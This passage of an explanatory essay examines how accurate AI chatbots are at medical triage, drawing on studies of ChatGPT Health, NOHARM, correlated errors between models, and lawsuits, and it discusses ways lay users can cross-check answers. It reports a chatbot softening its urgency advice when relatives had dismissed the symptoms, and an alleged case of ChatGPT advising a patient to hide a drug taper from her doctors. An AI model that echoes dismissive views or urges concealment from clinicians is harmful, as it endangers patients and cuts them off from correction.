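Ashley Alexander, who runs OpenAI's health products, told reporters in July that the latest GPT-5 models recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). If they did as well on the messages that worried people actually send, ChatGPT would be much safer than any symptom app in the audits of 2015 and 2020. To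 judge whether they do, a user would need to know which emergencies the company tested.

### The company's name and its interests

OpenAI's reputation is better evidence of medical ability than Alipay's reputation was for the Chinese users of Mighty Doctor, because a language model that reasons well in general usually knows a lot of medicine too. In the Oxford trial, the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. But the inference from general ability to medical ability can fail for a particular task. When Lynch showed photographs of moles to two of the strongest general models, an old specialised network beat them both.

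Goldman would also ask what OpenAI stands to gain. Fortune (2026) quotes the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo calling health "a core use case of ChatGPT". The company reserves its strongest health model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for subscribers, so a worried user has a reason to pay. OpenAI says it doesn't use connected records to target ads or train its main models, which removes two possible conflicts of interest. The main one remains, because OpenAI earns more if people trust ChatGPT with their health.

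The same interest also gives OpenAI a strong reason to avoid causing deaths. Unlike the maker of an obscure mole app, a company with 300 million weekly health users can expect lawsuits and headlines when its advice is bad. So OpenAI's interests don't show that its figures are false, but they are a reason to give an outside test more weight than an equally careful test by the company.

### The triage test

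The first outside test of ChatGPT Health began two days after its launch (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). Researchers from Mount Sinai in New York wrote pairs of vignettes. One vignette in each pair gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood results. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was. The researchers then entered every vignette 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms.

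The main test produced 960 answers. For half of these, physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, and the chatbot nearly always chose one of the two. The table shows the other half, where physicians accepted only one level.

| Right advice | Answers | Chatbot right | Too relaxed | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
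| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

News reports focused on the last row and said that ChatGPT Health had missed 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 33 of 64 answers, which covered only two scenarios. In one, a worsening asthma attack, the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 answers. In the other, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), its advice was not urgent enough in 5 of 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and the chatbot told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 of those answers.

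Two scenarios can't establish how often a chatbot misses emergencies in general, however many times the researchers enter each one. They do show a plausible weakness, since the chatbot recognised obvious emergencies but did worse on those that were still developing. A figure like OpenAI's 99% therefore depends heavily on the choice of cases. If a test contained 98 obvious emergencies and 2 developing ones, a chatbot that got all the obvious ones right and half of the developing ones wrong would score 99%.

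A patient would have had trouble finding fault with the asthma answers. The chatbot often pointed out that she could still speak in full sentences, which she could confirm, and concluded that she could wait a day or two. She couldn't know that her other measurements, including raised carbon dioxide in her blood, were signs that her breathing might soon fail. DHInsights (2026) reports that the chatbot sometimes described the danger correctly in its explanation but still recommended waiting.

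The researchers found no significant effect of race, sex or obstacles to getting care, although the test was too small to rule out moderate effects. But in borderline cases, the chatbot's advice shifted in 13.3% of answers when the message mentioned that others had played the symptoms down, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. Most of the shifts were towards less urgent care. A user whose husband thinks it's nothing may therefore get a reply that partly repeats his view and mistake it for a second opinion.

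The chatbot's suicide warnings were inconsistent. In one scenario, the patient had thought of a method, and a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 conversations. When the researchers added laboratory results to the same message, the banner never appeared.

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations typically unfold, and called it a "misleading reflection" of real performance. The company also told Medical Economics that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had told the chatbot to pick one of four letters without asking any questions. They expected real patients to get worse results, because patients would give less complete information than a doctor's vignette.

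#### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the answer format affected the measured results. Their co-author Enrico Coiera had argued in 2018 that Babylon's tests made its software look better than it was. His earlier criticism adds credibility to his objection to a test that showed an AI performing badly.

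They gave the published vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia. The table shows how often the advice was not urgent enough on the four vignettes that produced the 52% figure.

| How the case was put and answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original text, answer as one letter | 16.7% |
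| Original text, answer in the model's own words | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, one letter | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, own words | 50.0% |

This only partly supports OpenAI's defence. The models scored worst when they wrote freely, as they do for real users. But every free answer counted as a miss recommended seeing a doctor soon. In the ketoacidosis case, these answers typically advised the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if they were high or she couldn't check. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted such advice into a single letter, and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered 20 of 23 safe, and disagreed with the original study about how urgent the asthma case was.

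The safety of this kind of advice depends on the reader. A woman with a meter who reads the whole reply and follows it will be fine, but she may not be if she remembers only "see a doctor today" and waits until tomorrow. The Oxford participants often took away less than the chatbot had told them, so a careful conditional reply is probably less useful to a patient at home than it seems to a physician reading it on a screen. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the model when it can ask its questions and receive answers.

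Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a model they recorded as a version of GPT-5 mini. OpenAI had replaced it by the time most people could use ChatGPT Health, and in July free users had GPT-5.5 Instant. The models in the Australian replication are also out of date. The newer models are very probably better, but most of the evidence users can find about the current version comes from OpenAI, because outsiders need weeks or months to run and publish a test and OpenAI releases a new model about every two months.

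### Two wider tests

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured the potential harm of AI medical advice. The researchers took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and made 1,000 variants. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. In the 2026 update, the researchers asked 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians what to do, and counted the cases in which following the advice could cause severe harm.

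Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. The tools for clinicians, which look up medical sources before answering, did best as a group. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test that the patient needed. Lay readers would have trouble noticing an omission, because they would have to know what the answer should have included.

Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, so even the worst model was better than no action. This result doesn't carry over to people at home, and the percentages don't measure their risk, because every case had already puzzled a doctor enough to ask a specialist, and doctors had worded the questions. Most people who type in a symptom would recover if they did nothing. The more than eightfold difference between the best and worst systems still matters to lay users, because they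 can't see it.

Wu and colleagues also typed some of the cases by hand into AI products aimed at clinical use, instead of sending them to the models automatically. The products did worse than the models in every comparison the researchers could make. The tests took place at different times, so this is only weak evidence, but a model's published score may overstate how well an app that uses it performs.

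In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Two experts rated the 250 answers. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that they judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 49 (19.6% of the total) that were highly problematic. Grok gave more highly problematic answers than the others, but the chatbots did not differ significantly overall.

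The researchers chose subjects full of misinformation and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. That is a fair way to look for weaknesses, since people who have read a false claim about a cancer diet will also ask leading questions. But it can't show that a fifth of ordinary answers are dangerous, and the questions weren't about symptoms. All five companies have also replaced the models they offered in February 2025, though the manner of the answers may not have changed. ScienceAlert reports that the tested chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, and that none could reliably produce an accurate list of references.

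### Fewer warnings

Early chatbots often reminded people that they were not doctors. In 2025, Sonali Sharma and colleagues measured how often models released since 2022 still did so, using medical questions and images such as mammograms. The share of answers to the questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to about 1% for the 2025 models.

Users lose little information when the old disclaimers disappear if these appeared regardless of whether the answer was good, as the notices on mole apps did. But the disclaimers may have made people pause before acting, and without them a user could easily assume that someone has since approved chatbots for medical advice. The models did improve over the same period, so some of the extra confidence would be justified. OpenAI still says in its announcements that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check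 important information, but most people asking about a headache won't have read those announcements.

### Reported harm

The best-documented injury is a bromide poisoning that Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues described in 2025 in a journal of clinical cases. A 60-year-old man wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide that he bought online, and used it for three months. He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the normal upper limit, but he recovered in hospital.

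The bromide poisoning is certain because a laboratory measured the bromide, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain because the doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked an old version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the reply may have been correct for a question about cleaning.

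No court has yet tested the allegations in the American lawsuits. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on July 22, 2026. He claims that ChatGPT's advice delayed emergency treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). He accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and asks the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. The embolism happened in 2025, before that product existed.

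Reporters asked Alexander about the case the next day, when OpenAI opened the health feature to American users. She replied that treating chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions "really oversimplifies everything", that many people lack timely care, and that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment. Her first point is fair, since a man with a clot in his lungs may also put off going to hospital because of cost or optimism, but it doesn't address what the chatbot told him.

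In October the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer at Amazon who had epilepsy and died in February 2026, sued OpenAI and Altman in California. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports their claim that it also advised her to hide the change from her doctors. If the conversations show this, that advice would be worse than a missed diagnosis, because it would have cut her off from the people who could correct the schedule. Another suit, filed in September, concerns advice on treating a man's mental illness.

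Saved conversations may let the courts establish what ChatGPT wrote, but it will be harder to establish what each person would have done without it. Even if every allegation proved true, the cases would not show how often such things happen. If one adult in 2,000 has a pulmonary embolism each year, about 150,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every week would have one in a year, whatever it told them. There could be a single lawsuit whether ChatGPT had delayed treatment for ten of them or for ten thousand. Most victims of bad advice never sue, and some who sue may be wrong about the cause.

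A lawsuit is still useful evidence that a particular failure is possible, and it gives testers something specific to look for. OpenAI or an independent group could send current models a hundred differently worded requests for help stopping an epilepsy drug and publish how often the models complied.

### People without a doctor

Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the triage test, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. About 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, and people in places far from a hospital send about 580,000 health messages a week, according to DHInsights. Without the chatbot, these people would often have to use a search engine or wait. The Oxford participants did no better with a chatbot than with their usual sources, but they lived in a country where they could see a doctor for free.

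Some uses carry little risk even if the answer is poor. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* gives as examples translating medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. A doctor will usually see the result and can correct it. But if someone asks whether to go to hospital tonight and the answer is "no", nobody else may ever see it.

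Chatbots have also helped people whom doctors had failed to diagnose. In 2023 the American television programme *Today* reported on a mother whose son had been in pain for three years and had seen 17 doctors. She typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which the spinal cord is attached to the tissue around it. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis and operated. Neither this story nor the lawsuits show how often ChatGPT is right or wrong. Parents who took a wrong suggestion to a surgeon, for example, are unlikely to appear on television.

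Neither the news nor the courts will record the harm done when people ignore correct advice from ChatGPT. Suppose that in one week 30,000 people are correctly advised to go to an emergency department, and one in 20 ignores the advice after reading that ChatGPT misses half of all emergencies. That would leave 1,500 people at home who needed urgent care. None of them could sue OpenAI, because its advice was right. The headline would have misled them because it was based on two scenarios and concerned advice that was too relaxed, whereas they had been told to seek urgent care. In the same study, the chatbot sent every patient with signs of a stroke to hospital, and a reader who has those signs and gets that advice should go.

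## Cross-checking: what agreement between sources shows

Someone who isn't sure whether to believe a chatbot about her headache can ask another source and see whether the answers match. This takes no medical training, and several of the Chinese interviewees habitually compared apps.

Chatbot users seem to cross-check health information less often than people who use other online sources. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Of the 63 who used chatbots for health information, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice, so at least 18 had followed advice without checking it. With only 63 users, the true share who check could be between about 11% and 30%. People checked information from search engines, health websites, forums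 and social media more often, but they also followed it more often. Some chatbot users may not have checked because they didn't plan to act on the answer.

The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in early 2026. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other health professional, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Younger people followed up less. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health, and nearly six in ten of those (21% of the age group) had not followed up.

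Many of them had no need to follow up because their question was minor or their symptoms went away. Not every follow-up is a check on the AI either, since 41% of users said a major reason for asking was to look something up before deciding whether to see anyone.

### How sure people are that they can tell

In May 2026 KFF asked 2,480 adults whether they could tell true from false in health information from AI tools. Overall, 56% were confident they could and 44% were not. Among people who use AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident, compared with 51% of those who use it occasionally or never. Confidence seems to have grown since KFF's 2024 poll, in which 56% of adults were *not* confident about information from chatbots.

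In the full results of the same KFF poll, 80% of adults were confident they could tell true from false when the information came from a doctor. Few patients can check a doctor's diagnosis, so many respondents were probably reporting how much they trust doctors. The 69% may likewise reflect trust in AI more than an ability to catch its mistakes. In the experiment with HealthTap questions, lay readers rated inaccurate AI answers almost as highly as accurate ones.

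People without a regular doctor have the fewest ways to check. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* (2026), from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports that trust in AI is slightly higher among people without regular access to care. Burke-Garcia's *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (2025) reports that 6% of adults trusted AI more than their own health care provider and 15% trusted it as much. Four in ten said they would be more confident in AI health information if they could compare it with other information, but whether that confidence would be justified depends on what they compare it with.

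### What a matching answer is worth

Suppose a user consults a chatbot and an app, each right 70% of the time. Her symptoms have ten possible diagnoses, one of which is correct.

If two symptom checkers each choose among ten diagnoses, are right 70% of the time and make independent errors, both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If every wrong diagnosis is equally likely, two wrong answers match one time in nine, or in 1% of all cases. The tools therefore agree in 50% of cases, and their shared answer is right in 98% of those.

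Now suppose that the tools tend to fail on the same cases. Each is still wrong 30% of the time, but both are wrong in 20% of cases, and in 60% of those they give the same wrong answer. They therefore share a wrong answer in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of cases. Only the chatbot is wrong in 10% of cases and only the app in another 10%, so both are right in the remaining 60%. The tools agree in 60% + 12% = 72% of cases, and their shared answer is right in 60/72, or about 83%, of those.

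| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 490 | 600 |
| Only one right | 420 | 200 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 80 | 80 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 120 |
| Tools agree | 500 | 720 |
| Shared answers that are right | 98% | 83% |

When the two tools' errors are correlated, one in six of the answers they agree on is wrong, compared with one in fifty when errors are independent, even though each tool is just as accurate. The tools also agree more often, so the weaker check feels more reassuring. Comparing answers catches a mistake only when they differ. The chatbot makes 300 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and checking against the app exposes 290 of them if errors are independent but 180 if they are correlated.

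Agreement is weaker evidence for triage advice because there are fewer ways to be wrong. If the only choice is between seeing a doctor and staying at home, two wrong answers always match. If two tools are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 58 of 100 cases and are right in 49 of those, or 84%. If they are wrong together in 20% of cases, a shared answer is right only 75% of the time, hardly better than one tool alone.

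### Chatbots that make the same mistakes

The 60% in the calculation comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. The 42% fits a case with ten candidate diagnoses better, and using it raises the chance that the shared answer in the calculation is right from about 83% to 88%.

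Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Checking an answer with a chatbot from a different company might therefore help less than a user hopes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether statements were true. They split the rate at which two models accept the same false statement into the product of the models' error rates, which is the rate independent errors would give, and a term that grows with the correlation between their errors. In one comparison, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation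 from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted the same false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

Asking more chatbots helps less than one might expect, because they can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a 2026 test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the right answer was available but was outvoted.

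Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 newer models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model got the same 5.2% of open-ended mathematics questions wrong, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model that allowed for correlation. Models seem to fail together on the hardest questions.

None of these tests used patients' symptoms, but the same thing probably happens in medicine, partly because some illnesses are hard for anyone to recognise. Two chatbots with different training can both mistake a heart attack without chest pain for indigestion, and two doctors might too.

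Agreement between better models is still more trustworthy, because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose two strong chatbots are each right 90% of the time, both are wrong in 7% of cases, and they give the same wrong answer in 70% of those cases. An answer they agree on would be right about 95% of the time, but mostly because each chatbot is already right 90% of the time. Comparing their answers would still miss about half of either one's mistakes.

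#### Asking the same chatbot again

The easiest check is to ask the same chatbot the question again. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested this by asking a small language model medical exam questions, eight times each. All eight answers matched on 746 questions from MedQA, but 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

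The larger chatbots that most people use make fewer mistakes, but repeating a question to check their answers has the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, looked at 50 attempts by GPT-4.1 at each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the attempts at a question gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Consistency was still a weak sign of accuracy overall, so a chatbot that gives different answers to the same question deserves less trust than one that doesn't.

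Asking for the case against an answer is somewhat more useful, mainly when the model then drops the answer. Wang and colleagues retrieved documents that argued against each unanimous answer and told the model to reconsider. It dropped wrong answers 14% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the test, and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. At the middle of each range, an answer with a 13% chance of being wrong would have about a 41% chance if the model dropped it and about an 11% chance if the model kept it.

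A user can also look for contradictions. She could ask in one conversation whether it is safe to wait until Monday and in a new one whether she needs care tonight. If the chatbot answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and she needs no medical knowledge to see it. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite statements in this way to find mistakes that two models shared. Contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of these mistakes in the models' written answers. In the rest, the models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so the check would miss a chatbot that was wrong in the same way in both conversations.

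### When the search result is also an AI answer

A web search used to be a fairly independent check on a chatbot because it led to pages that people had written. Search engines now often put an AI summary above the links, so someone who asks Gemini about her headache and then searches on Google may read two answers from models made by the same company. KFF's March poll found that 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information in the past year, and KFF notes that many of them may be getting AI answers without looking for them.

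In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's summaries, called AI Overviews, had included false and misleading health information. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) describes one about liver function tests that experts called "dangerous" and "alarming". According to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, the summaries gave numerical ranges for normal results and could falsely reassure patients. Normal values vary with things like age and sex, so someone with liver disease might compare her result with the wrong range and conclude that she is well.

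Google removed the summaries for two searches about the normal range for liver tests, and Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that they were gone. But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded searches could still bring up a summary. Google told reporters that it acts when summaries lack context, but would not discuss individual removals. The Guardian's examples show that such errors happened, but not how common they were.

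Petrova (2026), writing on the news site PsyPost, reports a study in which one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the sources the summary cited. The study covered all topics, not only health. An unsupported claim can still be true, but a reader may take the links under a summary as confirmation of everything in it. If each summary makes five claims and the unsupported ones are spread at random, about 45% of summaries contain at least one.

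Lay people can do part of the checking themselves by opening the links. *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory study of 21 people in which one participant looked up the references ChatGPT had given him and found them all wrong. The study used a 2023 version of ChatGPT that could not browse the web, and references from current chatbots are more reliable. Participants trusted ChatGPT's health information slightly more than what they found through Google, 4.05 compared with 3.77 out of 5. Another participant said she would follow online advice to drink water and stay in bed but would not take a pill because of it, which is a sensible way to decide which answers need checking.

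If an AI summary misleads someone, nobody may ever find out. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that when AI guidance causes harm, there is no record outside the platform and no way for users to report it. People who cross-check with an AI summary therefore rely on a second source whose error rate they can't see either.

### One description for both sources

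Two independent sources can make the same mistake if the user gives both the same incomplete description. In the Oxford trial, one participant didn't mention that a headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised lying down in a dark room. If he had pasted the same message into another chatbot, he might well have received the same advice and felt reassured.

The effect can be as large as that of correlated errors between chatbots. Suppose a user leaves out a decisive detail in 200 of 1,000 cases, and no source can find the right diagnosis without it. In the other 800 cases each source is right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. Apart from the missing detail, their errors are independent. Both will be right in about 612 cases. If they name the same wrong illness in 60% of the 200 cases with a missing detail, they will share 120 mistakes, plus about one more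 by chance. A shared answer is then right about 83% of the time, the same as for the two correlated tools.

Clive Flashman (2026) of the charity Patient Safety Learning focuses on the user's side of the exchange in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, and wants the public to learn how to use these tools. For cross-checking, the most useful lesson is probably to write a fresh account for the second source instead of copying and pasting the first. A user who starts again with when the symptoms began, how quickly they came on and what has changed since may notice what she left out. She could also ask someone who has seen her ill to describe the symptoms, or ask the chatbot to question her before it answers.

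Users can also spoil the check by searching for the diagnosis instead of the symptoms. If a chatbot suggests migraine and a user searches for "migraine", every page will be about migraine, and most will list her bad headache and sensitivity to light. The pages would match just as well if she had meningitis, which can cause both symptoms. Searching for the symptoms could show her other possible causes.

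People who keep looking until a source agrees with them do even worse. A user who asks enough sources will eventually get two answers that her symptoms aren't serious, and if she stops there, the agreement mainly shows that she was looking for reassurance.

### Checks that a lay person can make

The table compares five ways to check a chatbot's answer. Independence here means how likely a source is to avoid the chatbot's mistakes, including mistakes that come from the user's own description.

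| Check | Independence | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second app or chatbot | Low for another chatbot, better for an app that asks its own questions | Usually free | Minutes |
| Web search | Low if she reads only the AI summary, moderate if she opens the pages | Free | Minutes |
| Official health site | High for the medical facts, but she has to match her symptoms to them | Free | Minutes |
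| Pharmacist | High, because a pharmacist can ask questions and see her | Usually free | Minutes to a day |
| Doctor | Highest, because a doctor can also examine her and order tests | Nothing to hundreds of dollars | Hours to weeks |

An official health site such as the NHS website, which many people in the Oxford trial's control group used, is the best free online check. Its editors are responsible for what it publishes, and its advice doesn't change with how a user words her question. It works best for questions with a definite answer, such as which symptoms mean that someone with a headache should call an ambulance. The user can then check whether she has any of the symptoms listed.

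A pharmacist may ask about the detail she left out, and can notice that she looks ill. The director of a poll of older Americans describes pharmacists and health care providers as trusted messengers for this group (Becker's Hospital Review, *Older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*). But a pharmacist can't order a scan, and works for a business that sells remedies.

Seeing a doctor is the strongest check on an AI's answer, but many people turn to AI because they can't or won't see one. eMarketer's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist* reports a survey of 5,660 US adults by West Health and Gallup. Among recent users of AI for health, 27% said they hadn't wanted to pay for a visit, 14% couldn't pay for one, 21% had no time and 16% couldn't get an appointment. Others use AI to prepare for seeing a doctor. According to Gallup, 69% of recent users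 under 30 did their own research with AI before an appointment, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over.

People with a chatbot's diagnosis should describe their symptoms to the doctor before they mention it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 randomized trial in which doctors trained in using AI were 14 percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses when they saw wrong suggestions from a language model. A doctor who first hears "ChatGPT thinks it's migraine" may be misled in the same way. The German app users who didn't mention their results therefore kept the doctor's judgment independent without meaning to, but they would have gained more by mentioning them at the end.

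Checking another source isn't worthwhile if the delay is dangerous and the answer wouldn't change what the user should do. Someone with crushing chest pain, for example, should call an ambulance without comparing apps.

### When disagreement is the useful signal

In the calculation with correlated errors, each tool has a 70% chance of being right. If the two agree, that chance rises to 83%. If they disagree, the chatbot is right in only 100 of 280 cases, or 36%, and neither tool is right in another 80. Disagreement therefore changes the chance that the chatbot is right much more than agreement does.

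Researchers who work with several language models have come to the same view. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on software tasks, calls agreement weak evidence of correctness and disagreement strong evidence that something needs checking. A second model, tried only to save money, exposed the study's first undetected error by giving a different result. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model's reaction to an answer predicted mistakes better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

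Disagreement about urgency matters most to a patient. If a chatbot suggests migraine and an app suggests tension headache, but both advise rest, she can leave the diagnosis open. If one advises rest and the other advises hospital, she has to choose, and for possible emergencies the safer rule is to follow the more urgent advice. Suppose that in 1,000 uses, two apps each catch 16 of 20 emergencies and raise 98 false alarms, and that their errors are independent. A user who goes to hospital if either app advises it would catch about 19 emergencies but would also get about 186 false alarms. A user who goes only if both advise it would catch about 13 emergencies. With three such apps, the factory packer in China, who waited for all of hers to agree, would catch about 10.

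The rule of following the more urgent advice fails if one source flags nearly everything, as some of the mole apps did. The person would then seek care nearly every time, and the other source would make little difference. A disagreement is most informative when both sources are usually right and neither is always cautious.

Disagreement can also point to the detail that matters. A patient who had typed both of the Oxford participants' headache messages and got GPT-4o's opposite replies could have compared the messages, noticed that only one said the pain came on suddenly, and asked herself whether hers had. That would have helped her more than asking another chatbot, because only she could know the answer.
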